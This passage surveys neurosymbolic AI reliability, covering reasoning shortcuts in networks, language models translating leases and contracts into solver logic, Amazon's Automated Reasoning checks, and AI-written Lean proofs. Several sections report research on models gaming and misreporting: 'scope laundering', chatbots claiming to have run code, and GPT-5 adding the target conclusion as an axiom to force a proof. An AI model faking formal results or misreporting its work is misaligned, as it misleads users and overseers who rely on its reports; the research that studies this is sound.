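Their main example is a car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. A network that outputs "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian always leads to the right decision. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on even when there are people in the road. The shortcut also makes the car's explanations wrong, because they cite a red light that is not there. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" symbol is on would still be valid, but it would not protect pedestrians, because the network turns on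 the "red light" symbol for them instead.

Shortcuts depend on four factors. The rules may allow the correct label to follow from the wrong concepts, the training examples may leave out the combinations that would expose the error, the training objective may reward only correct labels, and the network may be flexible enough to learn the wrong concepts. More data helps only with missing combinations. It does not help in the driving example, because swapping the two concepts never changes the decision.

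A network can also satisfy a rule trivially, which *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats as a separate kind of shortcut. For example, the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" holds for every picture if the network never reports a pedestrian. This risk is greatest when few examples have labels and the rules provide most of the training signal.

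The shortcuts in a task can be counted before the network is trained if the picture determines the true concepts and the concepts determine the label. The count is the number of readings that give the right label on every training example, minus one for the intended reading. In the example with digits from 0 to 4, each of the five digits can be read as any of the five, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 readings. Three of these give the right label on every training example, so there are two shortcuts.

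The number of shortcuts grows quickly when a network reads several things at once. Suppose the label records whether two bits differ. A network that sees both bits together could read each of the four possible pairs as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 readings. Sixteen of these always give the right label, and one of the sixteen is the correct reading, so 15 shortcuts remain even with complete data. If one network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

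A theorem from 2025 shows when the labels are enough for a network to learn the right concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, explains that, besides the two assumptions, the theorem requires a network to become less certain of the label when it splits its probability between concepts with different labels. DeepProbLog meets this requirement. If the count of shortcuts is also zero, every network that predicts the labels perfectly across the training distribution has learned the right concepts. The theorem gives no guarantee for a network that predicts the labels only fairly well.

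*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task. Comparing concepts two at a time can miss shortcuts. The paper constructs a task whose rules distinguish every pair of concepts but are still all satisfied when three or more concepts exchange meanings in a cycle.

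The count is manageable for smaller tasks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that turns it into a logic problem for an existing solver. With complete data on three bits, the tool finds 6 readings that fit the rule "all three are 1" and 24 that fit the rule "an odd number are 1". With a single training example, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192.

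### Good decisions from wrong concepts

Most evidence from real pictures comes from BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 16,082 examples for training and 4,572 for testing. The system must decide which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules use 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a green light or an obstacle. Because people have labeled these concepts, researchers can check what the network has learned.

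In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the action labels alone. Its F1 scores were 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. (F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 100.) For some actions, the network output the same combination of concepts whatever the picture showed. When they added concept labels to the training, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2.

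The difference between 39.4 and 100 overstates the effect of shortcuts. Even a network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3, partly because some labels for left turns were wrong. A better estimate is the 21 points gained by adding concept labels. The rest of the difference probably reflects difficult pictures and poor labels, which would limit any system.

BDD-OIA can't be used to test what happens when the rules change, so Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic version with rendered street scenes. They tested five systems on the ordinary rules and then on rules for an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Two of the systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, reason with given rules. The third, a concept bottleneck model, learns its own simple rule and had concept labels for about 700 examples. The other two are a plain neural network and one built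 on CLIP, a vision model pretrained on captioned images. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network with CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Every system did worse under the new rules, as we would expect if the concepts were wrong. But the concept scores don't predict the size of the drop. The system with CLIP had the lowest concept score, yet its performance fell the least, while the concept bottleneck model had the highest score and finished last. This may be partly because the score averages over all the concepts, while the ambulance rules depend especially on a few. The concept scores of the last two systems are also less reliable, because the researchers had to estimate the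 concepts from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise.

Pretraining on huge numbers of pictures could plausibly reduce shortcuts, because a model that matches pictures to captions has to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights, whatever a later driving rule requires. However, on a puzzle about colored shapes, a system that used CLIP, an older model of this kind, scored 99 on the answers and only 32 on the concepts. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open question whether large pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they cite 2025 findings that such models can misidentify basic visual concepts. In a related failure, language models were asked to write both the concepts and the program for a task, and they invented poorly grounded symbols that still produced accurate answers.

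### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. In the example with digits from 0 to 4, labeling pictures of the digit 2 is enough, since the sums then determine 3 and 4. A driving scene is much harder because a flexible network that sees the whole scene can learn the labeled combinations of concepts and still misread the others. In the worst case, someone must label every combination. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have up to 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million, although the traffic rules exclude some.

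Partial labels sometimes help very little. In another 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. A network can then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The researchers tried adding labels for some concepts, an entropy penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often, and reconstruction, which requires the system to redraw the picture from its concepts. The table gives F1 scores for the digits. The Semantic Loss system uses the logic as a penalty during training.

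| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single addition solved the problem for any system. One combination nearly solved it for two systems, but the third scored below 50. Semantic Loss scored above 99 on the sums in every row, so its users would not have noticed the problem from those scores.

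Reconstruction fails here because exchanging even and odd digits still gives every digit its own symbol, so the system can redraw the pictures. Reconstruction does prevent a network from reading two different digits as the same one, because the network could not then redraw both. It would therefore rule out both shortcuts in the earlier example, one of which reads 2 and 4 as 3, while the other reads 1 and 3 as 1.

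Training on several tasks together works well if the tasks complement each other. Suppose the system with digits from 0 to 4 must also predict products. If it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 1 and 2, it gets 2 × 3 wrong, because it computes 4 × 1 = 4 instead of 6. If it reads them as 3, 2 and 3, it gets 2 × 4 wrong, because it computes 3 × 3 = 9 instead of 8. Training on products therefore rules out both readings. In a similar experiment, all three systems scored about zero on the digits when they learned only sums, between 38 and 78 when they learned only products, and between 98 and 100 when they learned both.

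Training on a second task requires a second set of labels, and the task has to be one that rules out the shortcuts. The overview gives an example with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the system must also predict whether the first digit is larger, it can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 and still get every answer right. If it must predict the products instead, it can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. Adding both tasks rules out every shortcut in this example. For driving, it is much less obvious what the second task should be.

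Making the network read each object separately requires no extra labels, and it removed every shortcut in the experiment with all 100 pairs. It did not prevent shortcuts in the experiment with 16 pairs, where the networks already read each digit separately. In a street scene, the system must first find the objects, and the software that does this also makes mistakes.

### Ensembles that expose ambiguity

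If no practical remedy removes the shortcuts, a system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks on the same labels with an objective that favors different concept predictions. The predictions must still match for any concept that the labels determine, but they can differ for the rest. Where they differ, their average is uncertain.

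An ensemble of the three readings in the earlier example would agree on pictures of 0 and 1 and split three ways on 2, 3 and 4. The user would learn which digits to distrust without labeling any pictures. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks might have learned the same shortcut.

BEARS made the confidence of three existing systems more informative on four datasets, including BDD-OIA. It also helped choose which concepts to label, which reduces the effort needed for the most reliable remedy. However, it requires training perhaps five to ten networks instead of one, and the concepts remain wrong. An alternative from 2026, NeSyDM, trains a single network that fills in the concepts step by step. According to the overview, its results match or improve on those of BEARS.

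The system also has to keep track of which concepts belong together. In the example, all three readings give 5 for 2 + 3. But suppose the software first averages the probabilities for each picture and then treats the pictures as independent. The first digit is then equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and the second to be 3, 2 or 1. Only three of the nine pairs add up to 5, so the probability of the right answer falls from 1 to one third. To avoid this, the software should add the digits within each reading and then average the results.

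Many systems assume independence because it makes the logic much faster to evaluate. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the network then usually commits to one of several concepts that the data cannot distinguish. The paper argues that the network should instead spread the probability evenly over all of them.

### What should cross the boundary with a symbol

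Even a network with the right concepts is sometimes uncertain, and converting its output to a plain symbol discards that uncertainty. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to a pedestrian and 0.4 to a red light. If the software turns anything below 0.5 into "no", the logic program receives two negatives and the car drives on. If the program instead receives the probabilities and treats them as independent, the chance that the car should stop is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If both probabilities refer to a single object that could be a pedestrian or a red light but not both, the chance is 0.8. The result therefore depends on how the two possibilities are related as well as on their individual probabilities.

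*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes interface specifications for vehicles, drones and robots that contain learned parts. A network that detects a pedestrian should also pass on the supporting evidence, the place and time the detection applies to, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. The specification also fixes the vocabulary, units and coordinates. If the camera fails or the uncertainty is too high, the network should report "unknown", so that the planner can slow down instead of treating a missing detection as an empty road.

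These specifications consist of assumptions and expected properties. For instance, a detector might have to meet a stated error rate in daylight with a clean lens. Zheng and colleagues state explicitly that writing down a property does not guarantee that it holds. The specification gives testers and monitoring software something definite to check.

Schuler's doctoral project, described in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, develops a similar idea into a "seam contract" with four elements. A schema defines the data that crosses the boundary, including confidence, a timestamp and the model version. A versioned set of constraints lists the rules and assumptions in force, such as the maximum age of a detection. A monitor checks each item while the system runs and triggers a fallback if something is wrong. A trace records what the monitor checked and what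 the system then did.

In the driving example, the monitor could reject a detection that is two seconds old. It could not detect that the symbol "red light" actually means "pedestrian", because a shortcut produces data in the right format, on time and often with high confidence. Schuler recognizes this limit and distinguishes properties that software can check directly from those that need statistical tests or offline validation, such as whether a symbol has its intended meaning. For the ambulance, the most useful part of the contract may therefore be the version number on the rules. If the rule changed from "stop for red lights" to "ignore them in an emergency", a new version number would mark the old tests as out of date, so engineers would know to test the pedestrian detector against labeled pictures.

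Nobody has yet shown that such contracts work as a whole. Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda. Schuler has defined the framework and an evaluation plan, but has yet to build the prototype and test it in two settings, a simulated perception system and a language-model assistant that must follow company policies. The plan includes measuring how many violations the monitor catches, how much it slows the system, and how many faults go undetected when engineers rerun only the tests identified by the contract. Some components, including schema validation and runtime monitoring, are better established, and BEARS provides experimental evidence that a network can pass on useful uncertainty estimates for its concepts.

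## Ordinary language translated into logic for a solver

In the driving example, people wrote the rules and a network supplied the facts. A language model can supply both. It translates the clauses of a lease, contract or staff policy, and a question about them, into formulas, then passes these to a solver that works out what follows. The solver's conclusions follow reliably from the formulas, but they hold for the document only if the formulas preserve its meaning.

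### Entailed, contradicted or neither

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a set of formulas over numbers and other data can all be true together. If they can, it gives values that make them true. Most of the systems below use Z3, a free solver from Microsoft, or a similar one.

To find out whether a set of rules settles a statement, the software puts two questions to the solver:

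- Can the rules hold while the statement is false? If not, the rules entail the statement.
- Can the rules hold while the statement is true? If not, the rules contradict it.

If a statement and its negation are both possible under the rules, the rules leave the statement open, and researchers call it neutral. If neither is possible, the rules contradict each other. Every statement would then pass the test for entailment, so the software should check the rules for consistency first.

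Suppose a lease says, "Tenants may keep a pet if the landlord agrees in writing." The landlord has refused, and a tenant asks whether she may keep a cat. The model can translate the sentence as "if the landlord agrees, a pet is allowed" or as "a pet is allowed only if the landlord agrees". The table shows which situations fit each formula.

| Landlord agrees | Pet allowed | Read as "if" | Read as "only if" |
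|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fits | Fits |
| Yes | No | Breaks the rule | Fits |
| No | Yes | Fits | Breaks the rule |
| No | No | Fits | Fits |

After a refusal, only the last two rows matter. Under "if", both rows fit, so the solver reports that the lease doesn't settle the question. Under "only if", just the last row fits, so the solver answers no. The tenant therefore gets a different answer under each reading, although the solver is correct both times.

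Most landlords probably mean both "if" and "only if". With the "only if" formula alone, the solver could not confirm that a tenant with written consent may keep the cat, because the first two rows both fit the formula. The literal "if" is also a defensible reading of the sentence, so a reviewer looking for obvious mistakes may approve either formula.

### Translating can be harder than answering

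Handing the reasoning to a solver helps only if the model translates a problem more reliably than it answers it. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by having five models answer questions from four datasets directly, and then write formulas for Z3 to solve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without the solver and then with it.

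| Model | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9 → 94.2 | 100 → 99.8 | 94.5 → 50.0 | 78.3 → 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 100 → 45.0 | 93.3 → 59.6 | 82.9 → 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 → 49.4 | 99.4 → 74.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 | 85.8 → 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0 → 66.6 | 98.2 → 90.0 | 90.1 → 56.3 | 71.9 → 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40.6 → 75.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 73.2 | 67.6 → 45.0 |

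The paper's summary reports changes ranging from +34.8 per cent on logical tasks to −44.5 per cent on factual ones, but both figures come from sets of logic problems. The gain was Flash Lite's on ProofWriter, and the loss was o3-mini's on FOLIO. DeepSeek-V3 lost even more, 55 points, on ProntoQA. The difference between logical and factual tasks therefore doesn't explain the results. Ganguly and colleagues point out that ProofWriter states its premises explicitly, which leaves the translator less to fill in.

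The model matters as much as the task. DeepSeek-R1 was far better than Flash Lite at answering ProofWriter questions directly but far worse at translating them into logic, so a model that reasons well evidently doesn't always translate well.

A model's uncertainty about its own output was a poor predictor of errors. Ganguly and colleagues evaluated measures of uncertainty by how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measures based on DeepSeek-V3's token probabilities reached between 0.52 and 0.70. A better measure was how much the grammatical structure of the formulas varied when the model translated the same question many times. This reached 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, although o3-mini made few errors there, and only 0.54 for Flash Lite on the same questions.

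All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones translate better. But part of the difficulty will remain, because ordinary language is ambiguous. In the study's sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed," it's unclear whether "works hard" applies to math students or only to physics students, and the translator has to choose one reading to write a formula.

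### Three failures on real contracts

Lawyers rely on assumptions that contracts leave unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a solver uses only the literal text of a contract. The researchers started from ContractNLI, a collection of statements about 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Its original labels record how people interpret the contracts, so the researchers relabeled 400 examples by the strict definition of entailment. This changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailed to neutral.

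For example, one contract limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. This restricts the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, a condition that is easy to overlook.

Five models then classified an enlarged set of 610 examples in several ways. In one, the model wrote formulas and inferred what followed from them itself. In another, the solver Z3 ran the formulas. For all five models, the reported accuracy was 5 to 21 points higher with the model's own inference than with Z3. Three of the Z3 scores were below 49 per cent, and always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 per cent.

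Those figures make the solver look worse than it is, because much of the gap comes from code that never produced a usable result, which counted as a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.2's code failed this way in 23.6 per cent of cases. On the rest, the model scored about 59 per cent with the solver, not much below the 64 per cent it scored when it judged all the cases itself. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its reported accuracy is 74.5 per cent with the solver and 83.0 without, but the errors listed by type add up to only 12 per cent with the solver, which would make accuracy higher with the solver than without it.

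Wang and colleagues name three recurring failures:

- In scope laundering, the model presents a conclusion as the outcome of formal reasoning, but the solver, run on the same formulas, returns something else, typically "neutral". This happened in 15.3 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 per cent if invalid inputs are left out.
- In implicit constraint blindness, the formulas contain a constraint that settles the question. The solver uses it and gets the right answer, while the model overlooks it. The rate ranged from 0.7 to 4.4 per cent.
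- In program synthesis failures, the model writes faulty solver code, for example by mixing incompatible types of data. After three rounds of repair, the share of unusable code was zero for Claude and 28.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers have found chatbots falsely claiming to have run code. Scope laundering is similar and has the same remedy, which is to run the solver and keep its output where the model can't change it. The laundered answer may well be correct, since models often guess the accepted interpretation of a contract. But a user who needs proof that the contract's wording supports the answer doesn't have it.

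Running the solver doesn't help if the formulas contain invented rules. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added permissions and survival obligations that the clause doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues had told the models to write down assumptions from the legal context, so some additions were expected. Deciding which ones are legitimate is difficult, and people disagree about that too. The two annotators gave the same label in 81 per cent of cases and differed mostly over whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

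### When one model writes both the formulas and the proof

A model that has to deliver a proof could make its task easier by translating the problem inaccurately. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in English, 203 of them from FOLIO. The models wrote their formulas and proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean accepts any premise the model declares as an axiom, so a valid proof can depend on a false or invented premise.

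The researchers define formalization gaming as using an unfaithful translation to make possible a proof that a faithful one would not allow. To provoke it, they told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". In some runs they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. About 35 per cent of the FOLIO conclusions are true, so a faithful translator told to prove them all should fail on about 65 per cent. GPT-5 failed on 66 per cent without the hint and 62 per cent with it. When no answer was prescribed, both models correctly solved 85 to 87 per cent of the FOLIO problems for which Lean accepted their code, well above the solver scores in the earlier study. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different logic software and gave the models different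 help.

Splitting the work into two calls, one to write the formulas and another instructed to prove the result without changing them, made matters worse. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed attempt at the proof. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the added axiom was the conclusion it had to prove. A simple comparison of the formulas before and after the second call reveals the added axioms.

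DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas in the second call; its errors were already in the first. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs the unstated fact that the last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the conclusion itself, so the proof was trivial. Lean accepted it, and the final answer, "true", matched the label. The language model that judged the translations did not flag the error. GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but then reported the answer as uncertain.

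The finding that gaming is rare therefore covers only what the detection methods could find. Misstated mathematical theorems raise the same difficulty.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a translation system of this kind since August 2025. A company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into rules and variables. When the company's chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and an SMT solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules. The documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* states that the translation may contain errors, but that the validation is mathematically sound if the translation is correct.

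*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues on the team behind the product, gives an example of an error the solver catches. A park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 per cent. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, but this reduces the senior discount to 25 per cent. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. That is wrong, because using $15 of credits lowers her total from $35.75 to $35.34. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy. Two Claude models from 2025 both accepted the answer when asked to judge it themselves.

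The documentation also contains a version of the pet problem, apparently by accident. Its sample rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible for parental leave, but it doesn't make anyone else ineligible. Suppose that is the only rule and a chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months of service that she is eligible. The solver can't prove the answer wrong, so the result is "satisfiable", AWS's term for neutral. A company that blocked only "invalid" answers would let this one through.

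A result of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the statement may pass. The software lists the parts of a text it couldn't translate, but the customer's own program has to act on its findings.

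### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither announcement defines it. The closest measure in the team's paper is what An and colleagues call soundness, which is 100 per cent minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approve an answer. This is a looser standard than soundness in logic, which allows no wrong approvals.

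The paper reports a test with 1,689 decisions. The answer followed from the policy in 1,131 and did not in the other 558. The table compares the product, which by default requires three translations to agree, with a version that translates once and a language model that judges the answer directly.

| | Three translations agree | One translation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
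| Right approvals (of 1,131) | 169 | 317 | 622 |
| Wrong approvals (of 558) | 10 | 27 | 49 |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Approvals that were right | 94.4% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy | 42.4% | 50.2% | 67.0% |

The product reached 99.4 per cent soundness but recognized only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers. A program that rejected every answer would have 100 per cent soundness. The product's accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4 per cent in this test, and the advertised "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a poor description of its performance.

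A cautious check can still be useful when a wrong approval has serious consequences and a rejection only sends the answer back for rewriting. But a customer who sees an approved answer mainly wants to know how likely it is to be right, and on that measure the product is only slightly better than the judge. About one in 18 of the product's approvals was wrong, compared with one in 14 of the judge's, and because the product made only ten such errors, the difference could be due to chance. The product's soundness is higher mostly because it approves fewer answers. If the judge had also approved only 179 answers, at its usual error rate, about 13 would have been wrong and its soundness would have been 99.2 per cent.

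No outside test of the product seems to have been published, so all these figures come from Amazon. Unlike the judge, the solver can provide the rules behind each verdict for a person to inspect.

### Translating back into English

Checks on a translation differ in whether they tend to miss the same errors as the translator. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, concludes that solver-based checks are rigorous but partial, while language models can check the full meaning but provide no guarantees.

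*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a model's translation of a rule into logic. The model translates the formula back into English, then translates that English into logic again. The solver Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by looking for a case where they differ. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced equivalent formulas for 45 to 67 per cent at the first attempt. When Claude diagnosed which step had gone wrong and the translating model redid it, the figure rose to between 85 and 95 per cent.

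Agreement is moderate evidence of faithfulness. As a separate check, a small language model compared the original rules with their back-translations. It flagged the back-translation as contradicting the original or unrelated to it for about 16 per cent of the rules that passed and 29 per cent of those that failed. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that this model is unreliable on legal text.

The method can miss the translator's errors because it checks a formula against the original sentence only when the two formulas disagree. If the first translation drops a condition, the back-translation will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. Both readings of the lease would also pass. The "only if" formula becomes "Tenants may keep a pet only if the landlord agrees in writing", which translates back into the same formula. The back-translation is more useful to a person, who can compare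 it with the original sentence and notice the added "only".

### Comparing independent translations

Several models can translate the original sentence, and a solver can test whether their translations are equivalent. If one model translates the lease's condition as "if" and another as "only if", the solver returns a case where the translations differ, in which the tenant keeps a pet without the landlord's agreement. AWS's product shows the user such a case when its translations differ. This is the most helpful outcome because it exposes a hidden ambiguity that the landlord can resolve.

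Translators that agree may share the same misreading, because language models learn from similar text and could easily all take "if" literally. In Amazon's test, requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed 148 right ones. The other ten wrong approvals passed the unanimous vote, though some may come from errors in the translated policy, which the vote on the answer doesn't test.

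*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the other language models with a fixed grammar of English. The grammar derives the possible readings of a sentence by rule, and the software certifies a formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. This check is not subject to a language model's habitual errors. Its guarantee assumes that every reading the grammar derives is acceptable, and the certified reading may not be the one the writer intended. For the sentence about hard-working students, the grammar might well allow both readings, in which case the software would certify either formula. The software can also abstain when a sentence is beyond its scope.

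### Test cases and human review

A solver can also generate concrete situations that the translated rules allow, and a person can judge whether they should be possible. For the "if" version of the lease, it might produce a tenant who keeps a pet after the landlord has refused. A landlord would say at once that this isn't allowed, which exposes the missing half of the rule without anyone having to read a formula. Because the person supplies the expected answer, the test does not repeat the translator's reading of "if".

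Generated situations share the translation's omissions because they vary only the conditions that the formulas mention. If the translator dropped "in writing", no situation would involve a spoken promise. To find that gap, someone has to write test cases from the lease itself. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announces automatic question-and-answer tests for its policies. These tests save work, but they could contain the same misreading as the rules unless a person confirms the expected answers.

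People who review formal rules need help reading them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied rules that decide who may use which files and services in a cloud system. Reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of checking a rule change rose from 39 to 93 per cent when they had a readable summary of what the rules allow. A language model simplifies the summary, but the software measures how closely the simplified version matches the actual rules and uses an exact version if the match is poor. AWS's product simply fills fixed "if … then …" templates, so no language model can introduce an error at this stage.

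Human reviewers don't share the translator's blind spots, but they have their own, as the 81 per cent agreement on the contracts suggests, and they tire of long documents. Wang and colleagues therefore propose showing a lawyer only the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question. For the tenant with the cat, the solver would report that the lease doesn't settle the matter, but that assuming pets need written consent would. The landlord or a lawyer could then say whether the lease was meant that way.

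## Proofs written by AI and checked by Lean

A formal checker can do more for a proof than for a lease, because mathematical terms are defined far more precisely. In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote complete proofs of some very hard theorems in Lean, a proof assistant (software in which people and programs write proofs for a machine to check). Lean's approval is very strong evidence, but only for the formal statement that was checked, and only if the approval comes from the part of Lean that does the checking.

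### What the kernel certifies

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as a term, or expression, of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies this function, Lean only has to check that the input is a proof of A. If the input is a proof of C instead, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. To check that 1 + 1 = 2, Lean computes both sides and confirms that they are the same number.

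Lean's small core, the kernel, certifies that a term has a particular type, given certain axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Three axioms are standard. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection.

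Most people write tactics, which are commands that generate the term, instead of writing the term by hand. A language model can write tactics too. Nobody has to trust the model or the tactics, because the kernel checks the finished term.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several levels of checking. In the editor, a blue double check mark beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted its proof, but the proof may still rely on an unfinished lemma (a smaller theorem used along the way). An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and shows the gap as `sorryAx`.

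### A long proof of a short statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof, which a team of Claude agents wrote in eleven days. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code. People set some priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

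The final statement is enough to show what the 13 million lines prove. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces this statement, which is four short lines long. For natural numbers n, a, b and c, with n at least 3 and the others greater than 0, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. A reader who knows a little Lean can compare this with Fermat's claim in a minute.

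The intermediate results are harder to match with the literature. Asher used AI agents to compare some of them with the papers they came from and found many differences. For example, the textbook account defines a "modular" elliptic curve by its geometry, while the Lean definition requires matching lists of coefficients. Asher found no formal proof in the code that the two definitions agree. These differences matter to anyone who wants to cite the Lean version of an intermediate theorem, which the project's documentation warns against. They don't affect the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement doesn't mention modular curves. A badly chosen definition could prevent the agents from finishing the proof, but it couldn't make the kernel accept a false claim about whole numbers.

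The agents wrote some false lemmas. On the last day, one agent reviewed and approved a lemma, but another found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. The agents usually reviewed statements before working on them, because trying to prove a false lemma wastes effort.

The agents divided the work, and their platform tested each proof separately, assuming that any lemmas the proof used were true. Two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both pass without either being proved. To rule this out, Anthropic recompiled every proof and then built everything as a single Lean project, in which a theorem can use only what comes before it. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on anything beyond the three standard axioms. A tool called comparator then confirmed that the final theorem matched a reference statement, and nanoda,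 an independent kernel, accepted every declaration.

The check is mechanical, but a full build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 gibibytes of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes his attempt to compile the proof on his own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a larger machine.

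### Errors in published proofs

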